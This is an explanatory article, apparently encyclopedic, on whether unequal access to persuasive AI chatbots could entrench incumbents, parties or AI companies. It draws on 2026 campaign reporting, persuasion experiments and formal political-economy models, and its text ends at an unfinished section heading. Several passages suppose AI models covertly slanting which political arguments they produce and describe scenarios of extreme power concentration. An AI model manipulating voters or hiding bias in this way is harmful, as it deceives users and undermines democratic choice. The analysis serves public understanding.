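# Could unequal access to persuasive AI entrench incumbents and concentrate power?

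## What unequal access, incumbency and lock-in mean here

Persuasive AI is conversational software that someone has instructed to change what people think or do. It is built on the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a growing number of campaigns used AI chatbots to text voters. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running against Riley Moore, the sitting Republican congressman, in heavily Republican West Virginia. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), Parsi did so despite being "personally pretty against AI". These campaigns give a model approved material and instructions on how to engage voters. The model can then chat with thousands of people a day and record which issues matter to them. Some campaigns also have it argue for their candidate.

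Suppose that only one of the two candidates in such a district could hold a conversation like this with every voter. If only the challenger had the system, they might unseat a legislator who would otherwise have stayed. If only the legislator had it, they might keep a seat they would have lost in an even contest, and the office might then bring in money and attention that help secure a better system for the next race. That loop might be strong enough to keep legislators, ruling parties or AI companies in power after the public has turned against them, or the advantage might decide a few close races and fade once rivals buy the same tools. The question has become pressing because *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems now out-persuade expert humans in text conversation.

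### Use, reach and control of the models

One side can use capable models more than its rivals because it has more money, more skilled staff or fewer qualms. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reported in July 2026 that, according to experts, Republicans were adapting to AI faster than Democrats. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, suggested that this was because arguments over AI's environmental footprint and effect on labor weigh more heavily on Democratic politicians. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) also describes Republicans using Aaru, a platform that simulates pools of voters with AI agents, to poll the simulated voters and test advertisements on them before real voters see the ads.

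*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) describes a more drastic form of unequal access to software, with scenarios in which one laboratory or country alone holds the most advanced models. It may get there by slowly widening a lead, by a sudden jump in capability, or by seizing control of the systems through hacking, policy or force. A campaign that is slow to sign up for a texting service can correct the mistake before the next election, but a party can't do the same if nobody will sell to it or the law shuts it out.

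A capable model is of little use to a candidate who can't contact voters. Reach is the share of the electorate that receives and engages with a message. Campaigns get it through voter files (lists of registered voters, often with contact details and a record of past participation), phone numbers and social media platforms. Josh Justice, who runs a political texting company, told NPR that on social media the platform owns the relationship between candidate and voter. Governments may have their own channels, such as state television. One seller of AI texting told NPR that only about 5–10% of people respond, so anyone who expects AI to hold a conversation with every voter in a district is assuming as much about reach as about technology.

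The access gap is the difference between rivals in their ability to use persuasive AI and to reach people with it. The definition includes both abilities because a lead in one gives little advantage without the other.

Supplier control is the power of those who build or host AI models to decide which arguments the models will produce and for whom. It is separate from unequal access and can exist without it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even when both sides of a contest have the best systems, the companies behind those systems could tilt the result by choosing which positions their models will support. For example, the legislator and the challenger might subscribe to the same model, which produces fluent arguments for lower taxes but hedges whenever a campaign requests arguments for rent control. A candidate campaigning for rent control would then be at a disadvantage despite having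 equal access.

### Three kinds of incumbent

The incumbent in the West Virginia race is an individual office-holder. Political scientists use "incumbency advantage" for the causal effect of holding office on the chance of winning the next election. This excludes other reasons for winning, since a popular politician in a friendly district would often win even if holding office didn't help. An incumbent party is also distinct from an incumbent candidate. If a Republican House member retires and another Republican runs for the seat, the party is still the incumbent there although neither candidate is. The statistician Andrew Gelman draws this distinction in *Estimating the incumbent-party advantage and the incumbency advantage in House elections* (2005).

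A ruling party or government differs fundamentally from other incumbents because it controls the state. Levitsky and Way, in *Competitive Authoritarianism*, note that patronage jobs, local spending projects and privileged access to media and finance help incumbents in every democracy. They call the playing field uneven only when politicians widely abuse state institutions for partisan ends, the system consistently favors incumbents over the opposition, and the opposition's ability to organize and compete is seriously impaired. They describe competition in such countries as "real but unfair". These countries may still hold real elections, which opposition parties seriously contest and occasionally win.

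In the United States, contests for individual congressional seats are uneven, but the advantage goes to incumbents of both major parties. By the same reasoning, an AI system that helped every sitting member equally would make seats harder for challengers to win without giving either party control of the government. An advantage limited to the ruling party's members would be far more dangerous, even if it were smaller in each district.

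The remaining kind of incumbent is the dominant company, which is unelected and loses its market position when customers leave, a competitor overtakes it, or a court or legislature intervenes. Stead and Hobbs report that NVIDIA's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of global AI computing capacity. These figures show how concentrated AI hardware is, but chip makers don't decide what a chatbot says. The companies that matter most for persuasion are those that train the models or run them for others. They could use their advantage to help a politician or to argue against laws that threaten their own position.

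### Marginal shift and lock-in

A marginal shift is a change that can decide close contests but still lets people remove those in power. Lock-in means that people can no longer realistically remove those in power, even after they have failed or lost support.

Length of tenure does not distinguish incumbency from lock-in. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, point out that politicians who stay in office because voters continue to like them are not entrenched. Entrenchment, the legal term closest to lock-in, implies that the political system no longer responds when voters' preferences change. It need not involve election rules. In their leading example, a Republican legislature in Wisconsin used a 2011 labor law to weaken the public-sector unions that had supported Democratic candidates. A law that prevented the opposition from using AI texting would be similar.

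Levinson and Sachs offer two ways to measure entrenchment. The first compares the actual outcome with what a present majority wants. The second compares how hard an arrangement is to change with how hard it was to create. Under the second measure, an unpopular incumbent whom nobody can dislodge is not entrenched if she first had to beat a predecessor with the same advantages. An AI advantage that any incumbent would have might therefore not count as entrenching. The definition of lock-in above uses the first measure because voters would still be stuck with someone they wanted gone.

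Persuasion fits awkwardly into either scheme because it changes the preferences themselves. Levinson and Sachs note that if Social Security survives because Americans came to like it once they had it, one could call that entrenchment or ordinary politics. For their purposes, they take preferences as given, however people came by them. By that standard, a government that talked a majority into supporting it before every election would never count as entrenched, no matter how badly it had governed.

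A practical way to close that gap is to ask whether the advantage would survive a bad term in office, a rival catching up in technology, and a free election.

A member of Congress might win by one point only because their side alone has AI texting. They would lose the next election if a scandal cut their margin by three points, or if a challenger bought the same service and cancelled the advantage. The technology decided who held the seat for two years, but this is a marginal shift because the election is still free and the loser leaves office. If the system could persuade most voters not to blame the legislator for the scandal, the legislator could fail and still keep the seat. Persuasion alone would then have moved the case some way toward lock-in, without any tampering with ballots.

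How easily a rival can catch up depends on the kind of inequality. If the rival lacks money, the gap narrows as prices fall. A government's exclusive control of state television does not weaken by itself. If a supplier won't let its model generate arguments for the rival's side, the rival needs a different model that will, because subscribing to the same supplier leaves the restriction in place.

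In this test, a free election requires more than an honest count. Levitsky and Way argue in *Why Democracy Needs a Level Playing Field* (2010) that rulers can wear down competition without much fraud or repression by denying opponents finance and mass media until their parties weaken, collapse or go over to the government. Some rulers would lose a free election but remain in office because they never hold one. They are locked in too, but they stay in power through force or control of the count, and persuasive AI can at most have helped them reach that point.

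Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" more broadly. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world is locked in once uncertainty about its long-run outcome has fallen sharply. A regime could keep changing and still be locked in if an earlier event had narrowed where it would end up. Stead and Hobbs define "extreme power concentration" as a small group severely disempowering the majority of people in an order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. Political lock-in in a single country can fall well short of both definitions.

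### Reading the numbers

A persuasive effect is how much a message or conversation changes average attitudes or vote choice, measured in percentage points relative to a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, had people rate their agreement with a policy on scales from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Some people talked to a persuader, while the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. If average agreement rose from 40 to 49 in the first group and from 40 to 41 in the control group (invented figures), the persuasive effect would be 8 points. The remaining point would have happened without persuasion, perhaps because people answer a little differently the second time.

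An average shift of eight points on such a scale can mean that everyone moved by 8 or that one person in ten moved by 80. It does not mean that 8% of people changed sides, since someone who goes from 20 to 28 still disagrees. When the outcome is vote choice, eight points means that out of every hundred people who had the conversation, eight more choose the candidate than would have otherwise. The effect applies only to people who had the conversation, at the moment of measurement. Part of it may disappear over the following weeks and months, which researchers call decay.

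Persuasion also differs from turnout work, which gets existing supporters to cast a ballot rather than changing whom a voter supports. The two affect the vote margin, the winner's vote share minus the runner-up's, differently. If one candidate has 5,100 votes and the other has 4,900, the margin is 2 points. The race would be tied if 100 people switched from the leader to the trailing candidate, because each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. Through turnout alone, the trailing candidate would need 200 extra supporters to vote. The effect of persuasion also depends on how many voters it reaches. If a tenth of those voting had the conversation and it raised the candidate's share among them by 8 points at the opponent's expense, the candidate's share of the whole vote would rise by 0.8 points and the margin would move by 1.6.

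Experiments can measure a conversation, but nobody can assign seats in Congress at random to see whether holding one helps. Regression discontinuity is the usual substitute. It compares narrow winners with narrow losers, as if chance had decided between them. Eggers, Folke and colleagues (2013), in *On the Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design for Estimating Electoral Effects*, liken a very close election to a coin flip: different weather on the day could have reversed it. Districts that a party barely won should therefore resemble districts that it barely lost in everything except who took the seat. Write V for the party's margin in one election, positive if it won, and Y for its result in the next. The estimate is then

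average Y where V is just above zero − average Y where V is just below zero.

*Randomized Experiments from Non-random Selection in U.S. House Elections* (Lee, 2005) shows when this is legitimate. Candidates may influence V through effort, money or experience, as long as some chance remains in the final count and they cannot place themselves exactly on the winning side. If this condition holds, anything settled before the election, such as which party previously held the seat, should look the same on both sides of zero, which researchers can check. Lee also shows that the estimate is an average that gives most weight to candidates likely to end up in a close race, so it tells us little about a safe seat like the one in West Virginia. Because it follows the party from one election to the next, it measures the party's advantage in the district, not the individual member's.

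The winner of a close election is not always as good as random. In 2011 Caughey and Sekhon showed that narrow winners and narrow losers in U.S. House elections from 1942 to 2008 already differed markedly before the vote. Eggers and colleagues report that, in House races from 1946 to 2010, Democrats had won the previous election in almost 60% of the races they won by less than half a point, but in only about 25% of those they lost by less than half a point. They looked for the same pattern in more than 40,000 close races, including other American elections and contests in Britain, Canada, Germany, India and Brazil, and found it nowhere else. They conclude that the post-war House is an anomaly and that the method of comparing narrow winners with narrow losers holds up in general. Estimates from the House, which is among the most studied chambers, still need a check on who held the seat before.

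## The case that unequal access entrenches those who already have power

Rose Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, names persuasion alongside surveillance and control technologies as something that could let small groups entrench their rule. For persuasion, the claim is easier to examine as a chain of premises:

1. AI systems persuade people better than the staff and volunteers who now do the job.
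2. The best systems, and the channels for reaching people with them, go first to those who already have money or office.
3. Better persuasion wins elections and changes policy.
4. Winning brings more money, more data and more control over who else gets access.
5. The advantage therefore feeds itself, until nobody can realistically remove those who hold it.

### What would have to be true

Premise 1 has the most direct support, since AI beat both championship debaters and professional canvassers in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. This matters for entrenchment because money has never reliably bought persuasive talent, so a poor campaign with a good case and gifted volunteers could out-argue a rich one. Hackenburg and colleagues note the fear that contests now decided by motivation, reasoning and rhetorical skill could come to depend on access to the most powerful systems. For that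 to happen in an election, AI would have to keep its lead among voters who aren't paid to take part. The effect would also have to last until polling day, or the campaign would have to reach the same people again just before it.

Premise 2 requires the best system to persuade noticeably better than the one a poorer rival can afford, and to stay ahead for at least one election. According to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the persuasive power of near-future AI is likely to come less from model size than from prompting and post-training, the further training that adapts a model to a purpose. This favors the rich if the methods are secret or need expensive specialists. But a prompt is just text, so a rival who obtains it can use it almost immediately. An advantage in audience reach, such as control of a state broadcaster, is harder to copy.

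Premise 3 requires the side with better AI to change enough minds in the contests that matter, without the other side's efforts canceling the change. Policy can also change without an election. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on internet regulation in 2017, broadband providers orchestrated millions of fraudulent ones against it. Schneier and Sanders (2026) recall in *Is AI Good for Democracy?* that a 19-year-old student then submitted millions of comments in favor. Both sides used software that was primitive by today's standards. Agencies could easily dismiss such generic comments, but AI makes specific, well-informed ones easy to produce. Schneier and Sanders cite a 2025 estimate that people were already using AI to help write a fifth of public submissions to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The student's response also points to a possible weakness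 in premise 3, since a tactic that both sides can use may give neither an advantage.

The rewards in premise 4 depend on the kind of incumbent. A legislator can expect donations but has little say over who may buy AI. A ruling party may also control regulators and public broadcasters. Data could be valuable to any incumbent. Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 example transcripts, partly because transcripts labeled with how much each conversation changed the listener's mind could help train more persuasive models. A campaign that talked to a million voters and polled them afterwards would own a far larger collection of such transcripts. But the losing campaign might own one too, and the premise holds only if the winner gains something the loser doesn't.

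Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also depends on the strength of the loop. Suppose, with invented figures, that better AI gives an incumbent a 2-point advantage in every election, and that each win adds 30% of the current advantage to those 2 points at the next election. The advantage rises from 2 points to 2.6, then 2.78, and levels off just below 2.9, too little to offset a scandal that lost the incumbent three points. If each win added 50%, the advantage would level off at 4 points, enough to offset that scandal but not a recession that lost the incumbent five. The advantage would grow without limit only if each win added 100% or more. Predicting lock-in therefore requires assuming either a very strong loop or an initial advantage so large that the loop hardly matters.

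### Power for deployers and power for suppliers

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two routes by which AI persuasion could consolidate power. One is through deployers, the actors who can most easily get and use the best systems. These could be the actors who already have the most resources, such as large corporations, political campaigns and nation states. They already spend heavily on influencing the public, even though a single message may have only a modest effect, and AI could make that spending more effective. Because the systems are more persuasive than experts as well as amateurs, deployers could use them to replace the professionals in text-based campaigns, whereas a weaker system could only have assisted those professionals. Premises 1 to 5 describe this route.

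Suppliers could also gain power because they control what the models will argue. This argument does not depend on premise 2, since suppliers would have that control even if every candidate had the same subscription. A public fund that paid for poorer campaigns' AI would narrow the gap between campaigns, but it would not reduce suppliers' control and would bring them more customers.

Bias by AI suppliers would also entrench one side only under demanding conditions. The leading models would have to favor the same side, or there would have to be so few of them that one company's choice mattered. The difference would have to be large enough to affect what voters think. And campaigns would have to be unable to switch, either because they didn't notice the bias or because no comparable model would produce arguments for their side. A party would have good reason to look elsewhere if a company openly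 refused to help it, but weaker arguments for its positions would be harder to spot.

Schneier and Sanders describe the use of AI in politics, courts and publishing as a set of arms races, in which any advantage a deployer gains will probably be temporary because the other side can adopt the same technology. But the AI companies make money whoever is ahead, or as Schneier and Sanders put it, "the house always wins." This differs from a supplier's power to decide what a model will argue, because it would exist even if every model were even-handed. The money would entrench the companies politically only if it bought influence over the laws that govern them. Schneier and Sanders think that governments and citizens have substantial means of resisting, including antitrust law and public alternatives to corporate AI, so the concentration of power they describe is still reversible.

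### How large a shift is worth buying

An economic model from December 2025 formalizes part of the argument. A share p of the public supports policy 1, and the rest support policy 0. A ruling elite can enact a policy only if at least half the public accepts it, and gains H when it gets the policy it wants. The elite can shift public support by x at a cost of c(x). The cost is convex, so each additional point costs more than the one before. This is plausible if the elite persuades the easiest people first.

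Suppose the elite wants policy 1 but p is below one half. It needs a shift of ½ − p. Looking only at the current period, it will pay for that shift as long as

c(½ − p) ≤ H, which is the same as ½ − p ≤ Δ, where Δ = c⁻¹(H).

Δ is the largest shift worth buying. If the cost is c(x) = kx², then kΔ² = H and Δ = √(H/k).

If H = 1 and k = 25, Δ is 0.2. An elite whose policy has 30% support will pay to bring it to 50%. With 20% support it will give up, because reaching 50% would cost 25 × 0.3² = 2.25, more than twice what the policy is worth. If k is 4 instead, Δ is 0.5, so the elite can overturn even unanimous opposition, but moving support from zero to 50% costs all of H. Because of the square root, the cost of persuasion has to fall to a quarter for Δ to double.

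In the model, an elite without rivals keeps public opinion near an even split rather than building the largest majority it can, because the policy it wants may change with circumstances. A government that favors free trade today may want tariffs after a crisis. If it had already convinced 90% of the public that tariffs are harmful, it would have to change many people's minds. Near an even split, it can win a majority for either policy by persuading a small share of the public.

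The elite may even weaken support for a policy it currently wants. Suppose k = 25, the policy has 60% support, and there is an even chance that the elite will want the other policy next period. If the elite waits, it has a 50% chance of paying 0.25 for a ten-point shift, an expected cost of 0.125. If it lowers support to about 57% now, it pays about 0.03 today and expects to pay about 0.06 later, a total of roughly 0.08 with no discount for the future. The total is lower because two small shifts cost less than one large one, and the policy keeps its majority in the meantime. Over an unlimited horizon, a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and it moves opinion toward one faster when persuasion is cheaper. "Polarization" in this model means an even split, not how far apart the two halves are.

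The incentives change in the second version of the model, where two elites, A and B, take turns in power and always want opposite policies. In a two-period game, A governs first. When B takes over, it will overturn any majority against it that lies within Δ of one half, so an even split is dangerous for A. A may instead push support out to the "semi-lock" regions at ½ + Δ or ½ − Δ, where the expense of reversing the majority would cancel out B's gain from doing so.

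At k = 25, the boundaries are 70% and 30%. If support for policy 1 is at 60% and A wants that policy, raising support to 70% costs A 0.25. If A has a 90% chance of still wanting policy 1 next period, the move brings an expected future gain of 0.9. Doing nothing brings no future gain, because B would reverse the majority whenever that suited it. The lock is only partial because there is a 10% chance that circumstances will change and policy 1 will suit B, in which case A will have built a majority for its opponent.

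Lower persuasion costs do not necessarily strengthen this lock. At k = 4, A would have to move opinion to 100% or 0% to deter B. In the model's long-run simulations, opinion returns to an even split when costs are low, because neither side can prevent the other from reversing its work. This result depends on both elites facing the same costs.

In the model, unequal access means that A has the cheap technology (k = 4) while B still has the expensive one (k = 25). A can then move support from 50% to 70% for 0.16, while B would have to pay 1 to undo it. If B moved first, only unanimous support would be safe from A. Unequal access therefore restores the lock that cheap persuasion for both sides had removed. This is the model's best argument for the entrenchment view, but it also implies that the lock would weaken once B caught up.

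### From entrenched opinion to entrenched incumbents

The main objection is that nobody in the model keeps office by persuading people. A governs in odd-numbered periods and B in even-numbered ones, and the version with a single elite has no turnover at all. Public support determines which policy the ruling elite can enact but never who rules. A party that left office on schedule with 70% of the public attached to its tax policy would have entrenched an opinion, and perhaps a policy, but not its own hold on office.

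The model also assumes much of what premise 2 is supposed to establish, since only the elite in power can persuade anyone during its turn. The values of k used here are illustrative and not based on data about real persuasion.

A simple reply is to reinterpret p as support for keeping the incumbent and H as the value of staying in office. An incumbent could then stay in office even if support fell to 30% at k = 25, or to 0% at k = 4. If winning now also improves the chance of winning later, H includes part of the value of future terms, and even larger shifts are worth buying. But a real challenger would be persuading voters during the same campaign, so the outcome would depend on how much better or cheaper the incumbent's persuasion was. This version of the argument therefore requires an access gap from the start.

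The better reply is that in other models, survival in office does depend on who controls information. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat 2006) models voters who can't see for themselves whether the incumbent is bad and rely on media outlets that may find proof. The incumbent can pay the outlets to suppress it. Each outlet must receive as much as it would earn by being the only one with the story, so silencing many outlets is expensive. If staying in office is worth 10 and silencing each outlet costs 2, an incumbent facing four outlets will pay 8 to silence them, but one facing six won't pay 12. If half of all incumbents are bad and free media expose 60% of the bad ones, voters will replace 30% of incumbents, but they will replace none if the media are captured.

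If voters came to rely on a few AI models for political information, a government might need to win over only a few companies. The analogy to Besley and Prat's model is limited, because the model is more about suppressing news than about persuasion. Its media outlets can hide true news but can't invent any, and its voters are rational. Besley and Prat also compare 88 countries and find that chief executives had been in office for an average of 12.4 years where the state held a large share of the newspaper market, against 5.2 years elsewhere. They caution against reading this as causal, and rulers who stay longer also have more time to take over newspapers.

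*Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2011) models how propaganda itself affects a regime's survival. The regime falls if enough citizens act against it, but it can spend resources to make its overthrow look harder than it is. In an earlier working paper, *Information Revolutions and the Overthrow of Autocratic Regimes*, a regime is more likely to survive when manipulation takes fewer resources, which is the result closest to what the entrenchment view depends on.

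But Edmond also finds that the effect of a new technology depends on who controls it. Under early twentieth-century totalitarian regimes, radio and mass newspapers gave people more information but made it less reliable, and both changes helped the rulers. Social media can increase both quantity and reliability. In the model, a given percentage rise in reliability hurts the regime twice as much as the same rise in quantity helps it, so a technology that raised both equally would hurt the regime. AI that produced huge volumes of argument under a government's direction would resemble radio. Many independent AI systems that people could check against one another would be more like social media, if they made information more reliable.

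Incumbents can also change who votes. *The Curley Effect* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2005) models the strategy of James Michael Curley, a four-time mayor of Boston. Curley used wasteful redistribution to poor Irish residents and inflammatory rhetoric to encourage richer residents, who tended to oppose him, to leave the city. Boston stagnated, but the remaining electorate was friendlier to him. Incumbents can therefore gain vote share from policies that make their city poorer. This is close to lock-in, in which incumbents survive their failures, but it was incomplete, since Curley lost some of his races between 1913 and 1951. His strategy also worked by driving opponents away, not by changing their minds.

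These models answer the objection in principle because they show how control of information or of the electorate can keep a bad incumbent in office. None of them includes a conversation that changes a voter's mind, so they can't show how large the effect of persuasive AI would be.

The objection matters less for an AI company, which, like the single elite in the December 2025 model, cares about policy and never faces an election. If a company could keep the public divided over a law to break it up or restrict it, so that no majority formed behind the law, it would have much of the political protection it needed. It could still lose its position to a competitor or in court.

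## The case that the effect stays small or helps challengers

The argument for entrenchment depends on better AI changing many votes, mostly in favor of people who already have power. Some political scientists and communication researchers doubt that it will change many votes. Some campaign consultants expect it to matter a great deal, but think that poor and unknown candidates will gain the most. These two positions conflict, since a tool that changes few votes can't help challengers much either.

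### Receiving a message and accepting it

The small-effects view draws on political scientist John Zaller's model of how public opinion forms, which *Testing the RAS Model* describes as the most influential theory on the subject. In the model, a message changes someone's opinion only if they receive it, meaning they come across it and understand it, and then accept it. People who follow politics closely receive far more messages but are also better at resisting them. According to *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a summary of the theory, people resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings only if they know enough to notice the conflict. Messages are therefore often least likely to reach the voters they would most easily persuade.

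In an invented example, an electorate of 100,000 includes 20,000 people who follow politics closely. Each of them has a 50% chance of receiving a campaign's message and a 2% chance of accepting it if they do, so the campaign persuades 200 of them. The other 80,000 each have a 5% chance of receiving the message and a 10% chance of accepting it if they do, so the campaign persuades another 400. In total, it persuades 0.6% of the electorate. If researchers instead paid a random sample of the same electorate to sit through the message, everyone in the sample would receive it, and 8.4% would be persuaded.

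In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, notes that researchers paid the participants in a leading experiment to talk to an AI, and nobody knows whether people would engage in the same way without payment. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) call getting seen "the main bottleneck". AI makes a personalized message cheaper to write, but platforms still charge for access to voters, and the message has to compete with entertainment as well as other politics. One seller of AI texting reports a low response rate, which also suggests that voters' attention is hard to get.

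In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect most people to keep consuming little political news even if AI use becomes widespread. They also expect lasting changes in public opinion to remain hard to produce at scale.

Voters who do talk to a persuasive AI may discount what it says. *Perceived political bias in LLMs reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which an AI persuaded people less if they had first read a warning that it was politically biased. People who read a stronger version of the warning also wrote longer and more argumentative replies. A campaign's own chatbot is openly partisan, so it may face this resistance from the start. A supplier's hidden bias in a general-purpose assistant is more worrying, because people who think the assistant is neutral would not resist it in this way.

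People may accept an argument without changing their vote. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) cites research by Gabriel Lenz which found that presidents and presidential candidates can bring ordinary supporters round to their position on major issues, but that those supporters give the new opinions little weight when they vote. Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with policies, so a large effect in their experiments could mean a much smaller effect on votes.

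Zaller also thinks his original theory gave too little weight to opinions that leaders can't easily shape. John F. Kennedy had better access to the public than any rival. Yet in 1963 he believed voters would vote him out if he let South Vietnam fall to communism, and he acted on that belief, although polls showed no such deep commitment. An incumbent with a large advantage in communication may still prefer to follow public opinion rather than try to change it.

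### The Cambridge Analytica precedent

Simon sees the fear of AI persuasion as a revival of the fear about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that promoted microtargeting, which uses personal data to tailor messages to people's traits or interests. After 2016 many people believed that the firm had helped to swing the American presidential election and the British referendum on leaving the European Union. Critics argued even then that its campaigns were little more than marketing hype, and Simon writes that later research has largely debunked the claims made for microtargeting. Simon and Altay cite experiments in which tailoring a message to more than a few attributes brought diminishing returns, and others in which messages that GPT-4 had tailored to the reader did not do statistically better than untailored ones.

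The episode is a good reason to distrust vendors who advertise how persuasive they are. It is a weaker guide to conversational AI, because the evidence there comes from randomized experiments and the mechanism is different. Simon himself points out that AI persuades mainly through arguments dense with information, and that personalization adds only a little. The failure of microtargeting therefore doesn't count against the main way AI persuades.

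Part of the case for small effects has also weakened. In July 2025 Simon and Altay wrote that AI was not necessarily more persuasive than the most effective existing messages. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 participants, and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Standard advertisements are a lower bar than the most effective ones, but anyone who expects small effects now has to rely more on limited reach, on persuasion fading over time and on the other side's reply.

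### When rival campaigns cancel out

Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended the two-step model to citizens who receive two opposing flows of messages, as they do in a contested election. In this version, opinion change depends on the relative intensity of the two flows. Two equally intense campaigns may each win people over and leave each side's total support almost unchanged.

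In *Messages Received*, Bartels (1993) found that news coverage had offsetting effects in the 1980 race between President Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan. He used a survey that interviewed the same 758 people in winter, June and September, and corrected for random error in their answers. Between the winter and June interviews, regularly watching network news lowered people's rating of Carter's competence by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. Between June and September it raised the rating by about 4. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of about 3 points, but together they would leave Carter roughly where he began. Bartels also estimates that people had gained only a little over a third of their September information about politics and the candidates since the winter, so much of what they thought was in place before the public campaign began.

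But Bartels argues that consistent media messages favoring one side are likely to change opinion considerably over time. Opposing messages cancel out only when the sides are roughly balanced, so cancellation alone can't refute a worry about imbalance. Suppose each campaign wins over 3% of the electorate from the other. The margin doesn't move, so an observer might conclude that campaigning has no effect. If one side then gets better AI and wins over 5% while its rival still wins over 3%, its vote share rises by 2 points and the margin moves by 4.

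The small-effects view also depends on rivals catching up quickly. Simon and Altay concede that AI could benefit parties with greater resources in the short to medium term, but say that political actors have traditionally adapted to others' innovations. They also list unequal access to digital tools among the threats to elections that they consider more pressing than AI-generated content, which puts them closer to the entrenchment view on access than their title suggests.

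They also restrict their argument to broadly democratic systems. Nyhan and colleagues expect some of the largest effects where a state controls AI development and may build the regime's preferred narratives into the technology. Such a government would have less trouble getting citizens' attention, because they would bring their own questions to the system. Simon is more worried about elected leaders who violate the rule of law with impunity, and calls AI persuasion "the least of anyone's problems" by comparison.

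### Cheaper campaigns and unknown candidates

Some people expect AI to help challengers by lowering the cost of running for office. Martin Kurucz, who founded a Democratic fundraising company, called AI "a great equalizer" in Russell Berman's *Political Campaigns May Never Be the Same*, which Election Law Blog excerpted. If software can write press releases and identify likely supporters, a candidate has less need for expensive consultants. The article gives the example of a schoolteacher who runs for city council and drafts press releases between grading papers. Mark Meckler, a conservative organizer, similarly argues in Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections* (2026) that AI will change who can compete.

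Campaigns & Elections' *How AI Could Reshape Down-Ballot Campaigns* gives the most concrete example. Phil Vangelakos, who runs a Republican consulting firm, says that one employee can now use AI to make a television production in a few hours that a traditional producer would charge $20,000 or $30,000 for. His firm has started to accept state legislative candidates it would once have turned away. In a survey of nearly 1,000 local Democratic candidates, 49% said they had received only some, very little or none of the help they needed. AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* argues that cheap chatbots could also reproduce the personal contact with voters that used to require a large staff.

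Several of these advocates sell AI services, but the argument has a second part that does not depend on prices. Bartels expects messages to have their largest effects where existing opinions are weak, most notably for "new" candidates. His model treats a voter's new opinion as an average of the old opinion and the message, weighted by how certain each one is:

new opinion = (p × old opinion + m × message) / (p + m)

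Here p is the certainty of the old opinion and m is the certainty of the message. Suppose a voter rates both candidates at 40 out of 100, and each candidate delivers a message that would justify a rating of 80, with m = 1. The voter has known the incumbent for years, so p is 9, and the incumbent's rating rises 4 points to (9 × 40 + 80) / 10 = 44. The voter barely knows the challenger, so p is 1, and the challenger's rating rises to (40 + 80) / 2 = 60, a gain of 20 points, which is five times the incumbent's gain.

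The same arithmetic applies to attacks, which advocates of leveling tend to leave out. If the incumbent reaches a voter first with a message that would justify rating the challenger at 10, the challenger's rating falls from 40 to 25. An equally negative message about the incumbent would lower the incumbent's rating by only 3 points. The voter's opinion of the challenger would also become harder to change, since each message makes the voter more certain. Being unknown helps a candidate who can reach voters early but hurts one who can't, so this argument too depends on reach.

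Lower prices could help either rich or poor campaigns. AI lets poor campaigns afford some services that only rich ones used to buy, but it also lets candidates buy help they once had to earn, such as volunteers' phone calls. The Nation (2024) described AI callers that can make thousands of calls without a break. It noted that they could help underdogs such as Shamaine Daniels, a congressional candidate in Pennsylvania, but that a rich candidate with no popular base could buy them in large numbers. A popular challenger's volunteers would then be less of an advantage. Skill may matter as well. The Ash Center's *AI on the Ballot* reports that the maker of DonorAtlas, a fundraising tool, admitted that it mostly benefits people who are already good at fundraising: "We make the best better." Campaigns & Elections cites a University of Texas report that found local campaigns more willing than national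 ones to use generative AI, but warned that many small campaigns lack the money and know-how to use it fully.

### Twitter and donations to newcomers

Social media offers a better test than consultants' forecasts. In *Social Media and Political Contributions*, Petrova, Sen and Yildirim (2020) studied 1,834 politicians who opened Twitter accounts between 2009 and 2014 and were running for Congress. They compared donations in the weeks just before and just after each politician joined, and tested whether donations rose more in states where many people used Twitter than in states where few did. The comparison between states was needed because candidates may join Twitter just as their campaigns pick up, which should have raised donations in both groups of states.

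Joining Twitter raised donations by 1–3.1% more where Twitter use was high than where it was low for politicians who had never won election to Congress, but the effect was negligible for experienced politicians. The money came mainly from new donors, and the effect was larger for House candidates than for Senate candidates, whose names voters are more likely to know. Petrova and colleagues found no matching increase in campaign spending, press coverage or television advertising that could explain the result. The pattern fits Bartels's reasoning because it suggests that Twitter helped candidates reach people who hadn't heard of them.

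This is evidence for leveling, but the amounts are small. A hypothetical newcomer who would otherwise have raised $200,000 would gain at most about $6,000. The newcomers also include candidates for open seats, who face no incumbent. The study measured donations, not votes, and a 3% rise in a challenger's funds would decide few races, however effective each dollar was.

### British campaigns from 1857 to 2017

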